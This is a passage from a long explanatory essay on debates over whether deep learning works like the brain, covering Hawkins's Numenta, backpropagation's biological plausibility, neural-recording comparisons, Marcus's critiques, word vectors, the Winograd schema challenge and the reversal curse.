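This criticism weakens Ng's case less than it first appears to, because the one-algorithm hypothesis requires brain areas to run the same procedure, not to acquire a new one. Sur's group came to a similar view in 2000, suggesting that the primary sensory areas share certain operations whatever the sense. But the experiment compared one sensory area with another. As Makin and Krakauer note, nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. The ferret experiment is reasonable evidence that the early stages of vision and hearing have a lot in common, but very weak evidence about reasoning.

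Some evidence also suggests that brain regions are not interchangeable. In *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (1999), Pallas, Littman and Moore found that rewiring changed the links between the two halves of the brain but not those from thalamus to cortex. Sur's laboratory later taught mice to fear a light. The mice learned faster when the visual signals travelled through the auditory pathway, because the signals then reached a place with different connections.

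Even if the whole cortex used a single procedure, that procedure would not account for the whole brain. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) accepts the idea that columns of cortex carry out variations on one computation, but lists other structures with their own functions. The hippocampus stores memories of events, the basal ganglia help to select actions, and the cerebellum makes skilled movements automatic. Ng later became more cautious, telling students that he did not know whether the brain used one algorithm or a handful, and that nobody knew what the algorithm was.

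### From a single algorithm to deep learning

Suppose the cortex does run one learning procedure. Somebody still has to show that it resembles deep learning, and Ng's slides offer some evidence.

They describe sparse coding, a method that Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in 1996 to explain early vision. A patch of image measuring 14 by 14 pixels has 196 brightness values. The method learns a set of basic patterns and describes each patch as a mixture of very few of them. In one of Ng's examples, there are 64 patterns and a patch is roughly

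0.8 × pattern 36 + 0.3 × pattern 42 + 0.5 × pattern 63,

so 61 of the 64 numbers are zero. When the method learns from natural photographs, the patterns turn out to be edges at different angles. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges too, and Ng called the match quantitative. Nobody had told the program to look for edges.

However, the same slides contain a reason to discount the match. Ng's group compared several methods and found that most learned similar edges. One was k-means, which sorts patches into clusters and uses the average of each cluster as its pattern. It is among the simplest methods in machine learning and has no layers. With 4,000 patterns, k-means reached 79.6 percent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 78.9 percent for a convolutional network trained without labels. If such different methods all find edges, they probably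 do so because photographs are full of edges, and researchers cannot tell from the match with V1 which method the brain uses.

The amount of data deep learning needed is evidence against a close match with the brain. Stanford HAI's essay mentions a speech recogniser that learned from 11,940 hours of transcribed recordings. A child who followed the text while someone read aloud for two hours a day would need about 16 years to hear that much. The comparison is not quite fair, because children start with whatever evolution has built in and also learn from everything else around them. Still, it does not support the idea that children and deep learning systems already learned in the same way.

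### Hawkins's objection

Hawkins thought the problem started with studying still pictures. Eyes, heads and objects all move, so the brain receives a stream of changing signals and learns which patterns follow which. His example in MIT Technology Review was a video of a cat doing something funny, where the motion is what matters. Google's network had learned from single frames, so its training data didn't connect one moment with the next.

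He made the case at more length in The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014). He said researchers had found moving images too hard and had worked instead on recognising things in a fixed image, which was supposed to be a simpler version of the same problem. He thought recognising things in fixed images was a small and misleading part of the problem, and that focusing on it had left the field "fifty years tripped up". In his view, a system had to learn vision over time first.

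He also criticized the artificial neuron, which he considered a poor and outdated model of the real one. He said that the units in one type of network Hinton had used were "not even an approximation", and that however good deep learning turned out to be, "it's not a brain theory". He thought that refining methods that started from such a model would produce useful products but never general intelligence, because the architecture lacked the brain's means of taking in, storing and recalling information.

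The first complaint is much stronger, because a network that has seen only unconnected frames cannot learn how a cat moves. But the claim that general intelligence needs a realistic neuron holds only if the details of neurons matter to what they compute, and Hawkins could not yet show that they do by building a better system.

### What Numenta built

Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. According to BrainFacts' *Neuroscience*, the company believed its technology, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, could lead to machines that approach or exceed human performance on many cognitive tasks. This was a bolder claim than most advocates of deep learning were making at the time.

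The system's main job was to predict what comes next. Suppose it has learned two sequences of letters, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. It needs a record of how the sequence began to predict whether D or Y will follow C. In the version that Numenta developed from about 2010, each letter activates about 40 out of 2,048 columns of cells. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, but which of them fires depends on what came before. C therefore activates the same columns in both sequences but different cells within them, and those cells can predict D in one sequence and Y in the other.

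A cell makes its prediction by recognising a pattern of activity among other cells a moment earlier. It does this on its dendrites, the branches on which real neurons receive most of their signals. If the prediction is right, the connections that produced it get stronger. If no cell in an active column predicted the input, all of them fire, which signals that the input was unexpected, and the system starts learning a new sequence. The system learns continuously and without labels, whereas the deep networks of the time were trained first and then stayed fixed.

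Numenta used the system to predict energy consumption and to warn when a machine such as a windmill was about to fail. Digital Trends reported that IBM had a team of 100 people using the algorithms for work that included analysing satellite pictures of crops. In a direct comparison that Numenta's researchers published in 2016, the system predicted demand for New York taxis about as accurately as a leading recurrent network. The result was respectable but did not suggest that resembling the brain gave a large advantage. Hinton told The Register that Hawkins had "great insights" about what the brain must be computing, but called the algorithms themselves "disappointing" so far.

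Hawkins has since changed the theory. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he proposed that each column of cortex learns models of whole objects by tracking where on the object its input comes from, such as where a fingertip is touching a cup, and that the columns then vote on what the object is. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and became a separate non-profit organisation in 2025, is building an open-source system based on this theory. In 2025 its researchers tested whether the system could recognise a standard set of 77 household objects and work out their orientation. They reported that it learned quickly and could add new objects without forgetting old ones, which is difficult for ordinary deep networks. The project has not yet shown comparable results for language or mathematics.

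### Replies about time and realism

Deep learning did have a way of handling sequences. In a recurrent network, some units receive their own earlier outputs along with the new input. A single unit is enough to show the effect. Let its state h at each step be

h(now) = input + 0.5 × h(before).

If the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the state goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If they are 0, 0, 1, it ends at 1. The same numbers in a different order therefore produce a different final state. In a simple unit like this, an input's effect halves at every step and soon becomes negligible. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a gated unit that can hold a value for much longer.

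In 2013, Alex Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton applied a deep network of such units to speech. It got 17.7 percent of the speech sounds wrong, which was better than any network in Ba and Caruana's comparison on the same recordings. So Hawkins was wrong if he meant that deep learning could not handle time at all, but he was right about the work that had made the headlines, and some of his opponents agreed. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, told The Register that most current deep learning assumed something static and that he expected more emphasis on time. Ng said that researchers thought learning from sequences was important but had not found methods they were happy with, though his own slides listed gains on video, including a rise from 48 to 53 percent on one set of film clips.

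Hawkins's emphasis on predicting sequences looks much better today than it did in 2013. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and in 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a network that learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting missing parts. But prediction turned out to work without the biology, since these systems use backpropagation and units as simple as the ones he rejected. During training, the transformers behind most language models process a whole passage at once rather than one word at a time, with each word's position supplied as extra information.

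Hinton had recommended roughly this in a 2013 talk quoted by The Register. He said researchers should start with methods that work, make them more like the brain, and notice when this helps. Jeff Dean said that Google's team wanted to be "biologically inspired" without being "slavish" about it. Hawkins, by contrast, wanted to "re-create exactly" what the cortex does, as he put it in Digital Trends. There are good precedents for borrowing from the brain more loosely. According to Stanford HAI's essay, convolution and pooling both came from discoveries about the visual cortex, and neither required a realistic neuron.

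### Backpropagation and real neurons

Backpropagation was the part of deep learning with the least support from biology. It sends error signals back through the same connections that carried the original signals forward, whereas a real neuron sends its output down a long fibre in one direction. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on DNA, argued in Nature in 1989 that detailed information about errors was highly unlikely to travel back along the same fibre.

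A separate set of fibres could carry the errors, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections. In the example of two connections in a row, backpropagation multiplied the error signal, −2, by the later weight, 1, and the input, 2, which gave −4 for the earlier weight. In a brain, the fibre carrying the error back would also need a strength of exactly 1, and that strength would have to change whenever the forward connection's did. Nobody knew of a mechanism that would keep the two equal.

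In November 2014 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues reported that the forward and return weights need not be equal. They replaced the return weights with fixed random numbers. If the return weight in the example is 0.3, the correction signal becomes −2 × 0.3 × 2 = −1.2, which is smaller than it should be but still moves the earlier weight in the right direction. If the return weight is −0.3, the earlier weight first moves in the wrong direction and becomes negative. The later weight then adapts by turning negative too, so the product of the two is positive and the output still reaches its target of 2. The method worked about as well as backpropagation at recognizing handwritten digits.

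This weakened Crick's objection considerably, though it did not show that brains use any such method. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, found that this and similar methods performed far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Researchers have since made some of the alternatives work in deeper networks. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the units adjust their activity to reduce the mismatches before any weights change, so every connection needs only local information. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained such networks with more than 100 layers in 2025, but on simple image tasks. Researchers still do not know how the brain determines which of its 100 trillion connections to correct.

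Hinton had long hoped that building networks would help show how the brain learns. In Scientific American's *As Machines Get Smarter, Evidence Grows that They Learn Like Us*, he proposed trying various learning algorithms in simple models to "see which ones work". By 2023 he had come to suspect that backpropagation might be a better algorithm than whatever the brain uses, and he gave this as one reason for his alarm about AI. Skeptics had argued that deep learning would fall short of people because neurons lacked a counterpart to backpropagation, but Hinton came to see this difference as a reason it might overtake them.

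### Too abstract, or too uniform

Henry Markram, who led the European Union's Human Brain Project, wanted far more biological detail than Hawkins did. In 2009 he publicly attacked a large brain simulation by IBM because its neurons were points, with no branches and no realistic channels for electric current. By that standard, the units of a deep network hardly counted as neurons. Hinton replied in the same 2013 talk that Markram knew how to make something more and more like the brain but did not know how to make it work.

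The results have favoured Hinton on this point. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. It reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, which made it useful to neuroscientists, but it did not learn to perform any task. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing a simulation of a whole human brain.

In "The Atoms of Neural Computation", published in Science in 2014, Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean of Google argued that neuroscientists had spent decades looking for a single circuit that explained the cortex and had not found one. They suggested that the cortex might instead resemble a chip whose blocks engineers can set up for different jobs. Some blocks might choose the strongest of several signals, others might hold something in memory, and others might attach a value to a variable, the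 operation Marcus thought neural networks lacked. The cortex could then look uniform under the microscope and still carry out many kinds of computation.

The proposal explained the ferret results about as well as the one-algorithm hypothesis did, because visual and auditory areas might use the same kinds of block. It was also largely speculative, since Marcus and his colleagues suggested candidates for the blocks but in most cases could not identify the neurons that implemented them. At the time, the anatomical evidence did not strongly favour either side.

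The statistician Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that nobody should use the brain to make claims about what AI had achieved. In an October 2014 interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), he called it "patently false" that deep learning drew on an understanding of how the brain learns or decides. He said the networks had no dendrites and no spikes, the brief pulses with which neurons communicate. Each unit used the same mathematics as logistic regression, a statistical procedure from the 1950s that had nothing to do with neurons. He also thought that backpropagation, the field's greatest success, had been a step away from the brain. Jordan did not want to ban biological inspiration, which he said had been useful in the 1980s, when it encouraged people to think about computers that do many things at once.

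Jordan's criticism applies to Hawkins as well as to Ng. If neuroscience would need decades or even centuries to find its deep principles, as he believed, nobody in 2014 could say which features of the brain a machine had to copy. But he went too far if he meant that comparing the networks to the brain was meaningless, because neuroscientists had by then begun to measure how similar the two were.

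### Measuring the resemblance

The measurements came mainly from James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT. Signals in a monkey's visual system pass through a series of areas, including V4 and then the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where neurons respond to whole objects. The researchers recorded activity in both areas while monkeys looked at pictures of objects at various sizes, angles and positions against unrelated backgrounds.

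In *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (2013), Charles Cadieu and colleagues compared how easily a simple classifier could name the object from the recordings and from the units of various networks. Google's cat network did better than V4. The 2012 ImageNet winner roughly matched IT when the objects varied moderately and did better when they varied more. The researchers could record from only a small sample of the neurons in IT, so they compared the networks with an estimate of what the area could do.

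Two systems can be equally useful for naming objects and still work differently, so Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) made a more demanding comparison. They took a network that had learned to classify objects and tried to predict the response of each recording site in the monkeys from the network's units:

predicted response to image x = b + w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Here φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on are the outputs of the units in one layer when the network receives the image. The researchers chose the numbers b, w₁, w₂ and so on to fit the responses to some of the images, then tested the prediction on others. They did not adjust the network itself to fit the monkeys' responses.

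A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, and no model can predict that noise. The score is therefore the share of the repeatable variation that the model predicts. If 80 percent of a site's variation is repeatable and the model predicts 40 percent of the total, the score is 40 ÷ 80, or 50 percent.

The network's top layer scored 48.5 percent for IT, and the layer before it scored 51.7 percent for V4. Earlier models had done much worse on IT. The order of the layers also matched the order of the areas. Across many networks, those that classified objects better tended to predict IT better. Nobody had designed the networks to predict these areas, so the results were impressive evidence that training on object recognition leads to some of the same solutions as evolution and experience. They also contradict the strongest version of Hawkins's complaint, since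 networks with unrealistic neurons had predicted real neurons better than models neuroscientists had built by hand.

However, about half of the repeatable variation was still unexplained. The monkeys saw each picture for only about a tenth of a second, so the experiment covered just the first moments of looking at a still image, the same simplification that Hawkins objected to. Even a network that predicted IT perfectly would match only a part of the brain that people share with monkeys, which cannot read or do algebra.

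Later work has made it harder to treat the resemblance as a measure of progress toward human intelligence. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, who had trained more than 600 vision networks, reported that larger networks behaved more and more like people, but that their match with recordings from the visual system levelled off. In 2025 Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued that some of the most accurate vision models had become worse models of the primate brain than their predecessors. Yamins and colleagues had found that networks that recognised objects better also predicted activity in IT better, but this link held for the networks of 2014 and not for later ones.

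Neuroscientists have used the same method on language. They record brain activity while people read or listen to sentences, then try to predict it from the units of a language model. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some collections of recordings. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues urged caution about such results. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings from neighboring moments are similar. If researchers shuffle the recordings before dividing them into training and test sets, many test moments lie right beside training moments. With this kind of shuffling, a trivial model based only on which moments were close together beat the language models. On one widely used collection, sentence length and word position accounted for much of what an untrained network could predict.

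A real resemblance probably remains after such corrections, but it seems to involve only part of what language models can do. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models with the human language network at many points during training, and reported in 2025 that the match improved early and then levelled off. It followed the models' grammatical ability more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning, which both kept improving afterwards. In people, much of that knowledge and reasoning depends on brain areas outside the language network.

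## Tests of language, common sense and reasoning

Marcus's doubts about deep learning concerned what a network could represent and did not depend on how the brain works. He expected the problems to show in language and reasoning. In the New Yorker paragraph of November 2012, which he reprinted in Nautilus, he wrote that the networks had no way of representing causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and were likely to have difficulty acquiring abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". He added that they had no obvious way of drawing logical inferences and were a long way from integrating abstract knowledge, such as what objects are for and how people use them.

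Only the claim about causes was unqualified. A speaker in a Big Think video illustrated it with the example that people with bigger hands know more words, because adults have bigger hands and larger vocabularies than children. A neural network trained on such people could predict vocabulary from hand size quite well, but it would not have learned what would happen if a child's hands grew overnight. The same data would mislead any program that had no other information. A program can do better if it can run experiments or use what people already know about causes, but Marcus saw no place in a network for that knowledge.

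In Nautilus, Marcus used nonsense words to give an example of logic. If plonk implies queegle, and queegle is false, then plonk is false. An ordinary program can apply this rule to any two statements because it stores the rule separately from them. A network has only its weights, and in 2012 nobody could say where among them such a rule would be stored. Marcus saw the same problem with facts, as he knew of no obvious way to give a network the sentence "dogs have noses" and have it combine that fact with others.

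### Where the argument came from

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a similar case against an earlier generation of neural networks. They began by observing that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. Somebody who has memorised a phrase book lacks it, and could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

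Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" because the two sentences, and the thoughts they express, are built from the same parts by the same rules. A network with one unit for John as the lover and an unrelated unit for John as the beloved could learn to use the first without the second. Its design would not explain why people never understand one sentence without being able to understand the other.

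They accepted that a network could be systematic, since an engineer can build a symbol-manipulating machine out of neuron-like units, just as computer makers build one out of transistors. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who offers neural networks as a theory of the mind. A network that is not systematic fails to explain thought, and one that is systematic because it implements symbols is not an alternative to a symbolic theory. An engineer who only wants a machine that works can accept the second outcome.

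Marcus turned this argument into experiments. In *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, the book he first published in 2001, he trained a small network to copy strings of four digits. The examples were of this kind:

1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110, 0000 → 0000.

Asked what should follow 1111, nearly everybody answers 1111. The network generally answered 1110.

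Backpropagation corrects each weight in proportion to the number that arrives along its connection. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the connections leaving the fourth input unit received corrections of zero and never changed. The right answer for the fourth output unit was also always 0, so training pushed that unit to produce 0 whatever the other digits were. The other three output units had learned to copy, but the fourth could not benefit, because the corrections to the weights feeding an output unit depend only on that unit's own error. Marcus stressed that the network had made no mathematical mistake, since the probability of the last digit being 1 in its training examples was exactly zero.

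He also ruled out the simplest explanation for the failure, that the fourth unit had never been switched on. He trained another network both to copy digits and to invert them, swapping 1s and 0s, with an extra input unit indicating which task to perform. The network was trained to invert all 16 strings, which gave it plenty of experience with a final 1, but to copy only strings that ended in 0. It still could not copy 1111.

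The word "sibling" raised the same difficulty. In the 1980s, Hinton had built a network that learned relationships in family trees, with a separate unit for each person. Anyone who hears that Dweezil is Moon's sibling knows that Moon is also Dweezil's sibling. According to Marcus, Hinton's network could not draw this conclusion about a new person, and Hinton had tested it only on people it had already learned many facts about.

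Marcus turned to babies for evidence that people do generalise in this way. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences with a pattern such as ABA, for example "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The babies then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and listened longer to ones that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". They had evidently picked up a pattern that did not depend on particular syllables. This is good evidence that people can detect repetition very early in life, although repetition may be an unusually easy relation to notice.

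The copying result is convincing, but it depends on how the network receives its input. If one unit carries the whole number, a single connection with a weight of 1 copies any number, including those absent from its training data. Marcus pointed this out himself and added that such a simple network can do little else. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) describes the same dependence on encoding and training procedure, and *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) shows that researchers were still working on versions of his test. So in 2012 Marcus had identified and clearly explained a real weakness of one kind of network, but he had not proved that every network trained by backpropagation must share it.

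### Arithmetic with words

The advocates' most striking evidence about language came from Google in January 2013, when Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues published *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. They trained networks to give every word a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In their skip-gram method, the network is trained to predict the words up to ten places before and after a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and the training text needs no labels.

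The surprise was that simple arithmetic on the vectors could complete analogies. To find the word that is to "woman" as "king" is to "man", the program computes king − man + woman and looks for the nearest word. Here is an invented example with two numbers per word:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (9, 5) |
| man | (2, 5) |
| woman | (2, 4) |
| queen | (8, 2) |
| throne | (9, 0) |

The sum gives (9 − 2 + 2, 5 − 5 + 4) = (9, 4). Mikolov and colleagues measured nearness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b,

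cos = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For (9, 4) and queen, this is (72 + 8) / (9.85 × 8.25), or about 0.985. Throne scores 0.914. But king scores 0.996 and would win, because subtracting "man" and adding "woman" has hardly moved the point. The program therefore ignores the three words in the question, and the answer is "queen".

Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and 10,675 about grammar, such as matching "swimming" to "swam". They accepted only the exact word expected, so synonyms counted as wrong. They compared four kinds of network, each trained on 320 million words and representing each word with 640 numbers.

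| Network | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9% | 36% |
| Ordinary, with a hidden layer | 23% | 53% |
| Predicts a word from its neighbours | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

Guessing from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would have scored almost nothing. In a simpler test limited to common words, accuracy rose from 13.4 percent with 50 numbers per word and 24 million words of text to 50.4 percent with 600 numbers per word and 783 million words of text.

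The scores overstate the method's ability in some ways. Mikolov and colleagues produced thousands of questions by recombining short lists of pairs. They made about 2,500 questions from just 68 American cities and their states, so the questions are far from independent tests. The scores also depend heavily on excluding the words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen, a linguist, reported in 2016 that accuracy fell sharply when he allowed those words, because the nearest word was often one of them.

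Skip-gram was not a deep network. Mikolov and colleagues had removed the hidden layer to save computation, so the result that best showed a network capturing relations between words did not depend on depth. It did not depend on the network being so simple either. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) notes that the vectors of recurrent networks, which are nonlinear, also got much better at analogies as the training data grew.

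Word vectors partly answered Marcus's criticism, because a relation such as "capital of" had emerged as a rough direction in the vector space without anyone programming it. But a set of word vectors cannot record who did what to whom. Adding the vectors for "John", "loves", "the" and "girl" gives the same total in any order, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same sum.

### A network that judged film reviews

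A Stanford group that included Ng tried to deal with word order and sentence structure directly. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) trained a network to judge whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. They used software to split 11,855 sentences into nested phrases and paid online workers to rate all 215,154 phrases. The network could therefore learn from the ratings of phrases such as "not very good" and "very good" as well as from the rating of the whole sentence.

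The network worked up from single words. At each step it took the vectors a and b of two neighbouring phrases, joined them end to end into one vector c, and computed the vector for the combined phrase as

f(Wc + cᵀVc).

W and V hold weights, and f is an S-shaped curve. The first part takes a weighted sum of the numbers in c. The second multiplies these numbers by one another, which lets one phrase change the effect of the next.

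Multiplication helps a network handle negation. Suppose each word is represented by a single number, with "good" as 1 and "bad" as −1. If the network can only add, "not good" will always score higher than "not bad", whatever number it gives to "not". If it can multiply and "not" is −1, "not good" becomes −1 and "not bad" becomes 1.

The review *Socher et al. Recursive Deep Models* on glia.ca reports that accuracy in classifying single sentences as positive or negative rose from 80 to 85.4 percent. The paper's own comparison showed a smaller gap, since a standard method that counted pairs of adjacent words reached 83.1 percent on the same sentences. On a five-grade scale from very negative to very positive, the network graded 45.7 percent of whole sentences correctly. It did much better than the other methods on negation. Of the positive sentences that the group had paired with a negated version,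 it handled 71.4 percent correctly, against 19 percent for the word-pair method, though there were only 21 such sentences.

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave the system sentences of their own and found some that it misread. They chose the sentences by hand, so the trials were informal. A few failures also give almost no indication of how often a system fails. At its published accuracy of 85.4 percent, the system would misread about one sentence in seven, and somebody who typed in ten ordinary film-review sentences would have about a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.854¹⁰) of finding at least one mistake.

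A single example can refute a claim that a system has understood something in general. One clear misreading of "not" is enough to show that a network has not mastered negation, and two sentences that differ by a single word can show what it has missed. Marcus used examples this way for years. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus (2016) described Google software that could caption a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee but mistook a street sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator full of food. The mistake shows that the software produced its correct captions by a method that sometimes fails. Chopra had complained in 2014 that Marcus relied on "easy puncturing of over-inflated pretension". The complaint is partly fair, because refuting a large claim is useful but does not show how much of a smaller claim is true.

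### Questions meant to resist tricks

A better test would need many questions, written in advance and designed so that a program could not answer them by a shortcut. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed such a test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words. Each sentence contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the differing words determine which. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had used such a pair in 1972.

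The OSINT Journal (2013) reprinted an example: "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was so small." The question is what was small, and the answer is the suitcase. If "small" becomes "big", the answer becomes the trophy. People find this so obvious that they rarely notice the ambiguity, but the two sentences have identical grammar. A program that ignores the changed word must give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right, which is no better than guessing.

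Levesque and colleagues warned against questions that were easier than they looked. A program could work out what "they" refers to in "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" by knowing only that pills are never pregnant. It could answer a similar question about "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" just by noticing that "fast" and "racecar" often occur together. A good schema should not be solvable by searching a large collection of text for such associations.

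Levesque explained the thinking behind the test in "On Our Best Behaviour", a lecture to an international AI conference in August 2013. He wanted to replace Alan Turing's 1950 test, which *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) describes as a machine trying to trick an interrogator into believing it is human. Contests of this sort had mostly rewarded evasive answers, jokes and emotional outbursts, and Levesque thought they tested a program's ability to deceive.

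A program could also answer plain questions by a shortcut. Levesque asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person thinks of the short legs and the high fences and says no. A program could search the web for crocodiles in steeplechases, find none, and also say no. It would be right without using any knowledge of crocodiles, but the same method would give the wrong answer about anything that was possible but that nobody had written about.

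Marcus made the point more sharply with another schema: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam." Suppose the reader has never heard of styrofoam. Learning that it is usually white and that a chemical company owns the trademark would not settle whether "it" means the ball or the table, but learning that it is 98 percent air would show that "it" means the table. Statistics about the unfamiliar word could not have helped, because there were none. A person gets the answer by combining a new fact with what they know about tables, an ability Marcus thought the networks lacked.

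### Prediction and explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky had a different objection, which would apply even if networks passed every test. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he criticised researchers who measured success by how well a statistical model predicted unanalysed data. In his view, science looks for principles. Someone who filmed enough of what happens outside a window might predict what comes next better than a physicist could, but would have no theory of physics.

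Norvig, Google's research director, replied in an essay the same year. He agreed that prediction alone does not make a science but thought Chomsky had the history wrong, since scientists have always alternated between gathering facts and explaining them. He also argued that language is full of particular habits that no short list of principles captures. Chomsky had once claimed that any statistical model would have to treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally improbable, because neither had ever occurred. Norvig cited work from 2000 in which a statistical model trained on newspapers gave the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher.

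Pinker and Chomsky were partly answering different questions. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker separates the scientific question of whether people think the way these networks do from the engineering question of whether enlarging the networks is the way to humanlike AI. Chomsky's objection mainly concerns the scientific question. A machine could match people at every intellectual task without helping linguists understand how children learn grammar.

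### How language models passed the test

In the only official contest based on the Winograd test, held in 2016, the best program answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, not much better than guessing. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used language models to calculate which version was more probable. In the trophy example, this meant comparing the probability of "was so small" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". Their models answered 63.7 percent of the questions correctly without any training on schemas.

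The decisive gain came in 2019, when Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers. A language model trained on these as well as on ordinary text answered 90.1 percent of the original questions correctly. *What does it mean for AI to 'understand'?*, an essay reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project in 2022, still called the test perhaps the best way to assess machine understanding, although programs had already passed it.

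In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", published the same year, Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, accepted that language models had beaten the test, but not that the models had acquired common sense. They concluded that a task chosen as a proxy for an ability can be solved without that ability.

There were independent reasons to doubt these results, although Marcus's objection looks like moving the goalposts, as his critics have said. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that 37 of the 273 standard questions could be answered using the word associations that Levesque had wanted to exclude. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score expected from guessing from 50 percent to 25. They also tested models without the special training. Popular language models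 of the time then did no better than chance, which suggests that much of the improvement had come from practising on similar problems.

Later models make the sceptical reading harder to defend. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande after seeing only five examples, compared with about 94 percent for people. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain that score. But models are now trained on so much text, including published tests, that nobody can be sure a question is new to them. Levesque worried about programs that looked up answers on the web, but in 2013 he had less reason to worry about programs already trained on most of it.

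Marcus also argued, in 2016, that deep learning would never have enough data to master language, because linguists would have to label each sentence with its meaning. This was a good objection to supervised learning, but networks can learn to predict the next word without such labels, and this training turned out to teach them a great deal about meaning.

### Relations that run one way

The problem of Dweezil and Moon persisted to some extent in large language models. In September 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. They made up facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained language models on sentences that gave the name first. The models could then often complete a sentence that began with the name, but when asked who composed the piece, they almost never gave the right name.

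The researchers found the same pattern with real celebrities. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's mother 79 percent of the time but, given the mother, named her famous child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

Marcus's analysis of training explains this fairly well. Learning to predict B after A changes the weights that lead from A to B, but it need not strengthen the path from B to A, even when the two statements mean the same thing. People show a milder form of this problem. Most cannot recite the alphabet backwards, but anyone who has just learned who composed a piece can also answer when asked what that person composed.

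However, the failure concerned facts stored in the weights. If the sentence about Hawthorne was in the prompt, the model could easily reverse it. So the network could handle the relation to some extent but could not apply it to what it had memorised. Other researchers have since reduced the problem by also training on reversed text, but this means that people supply the symmetry that Marcus said a network would not learn on its own.

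Tests of causal reasoning also gave mixed results. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could tell which of two related things, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other in about 97 percent of cases, far better than programs that used only measurements. GPT-4 was given the names of the two things, and people have often written about such pairs. It had therefore learned much of what people know about causes, which answers Marcus's complaint that the networks had no way to represent that knowledge. The result does not show whether a model can work out a cause that nobody has described.

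### New rules and research mathematics

By then test designers had learned from Levesque and were trying to write problems that a program could not solve just by having read a lot of text. ARC-AGI-2, which François Chollet and colleagues released in March 2025, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, such as reflecting a shape or filling in the gaps of a pattern, and the program has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The task is similar to the copying test, since the program must work out a rule from a few cases and apply it to an item it has never seen. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. When the test came out, ordinary language models scored zero, and models that reason at length before answering scored a few percent.

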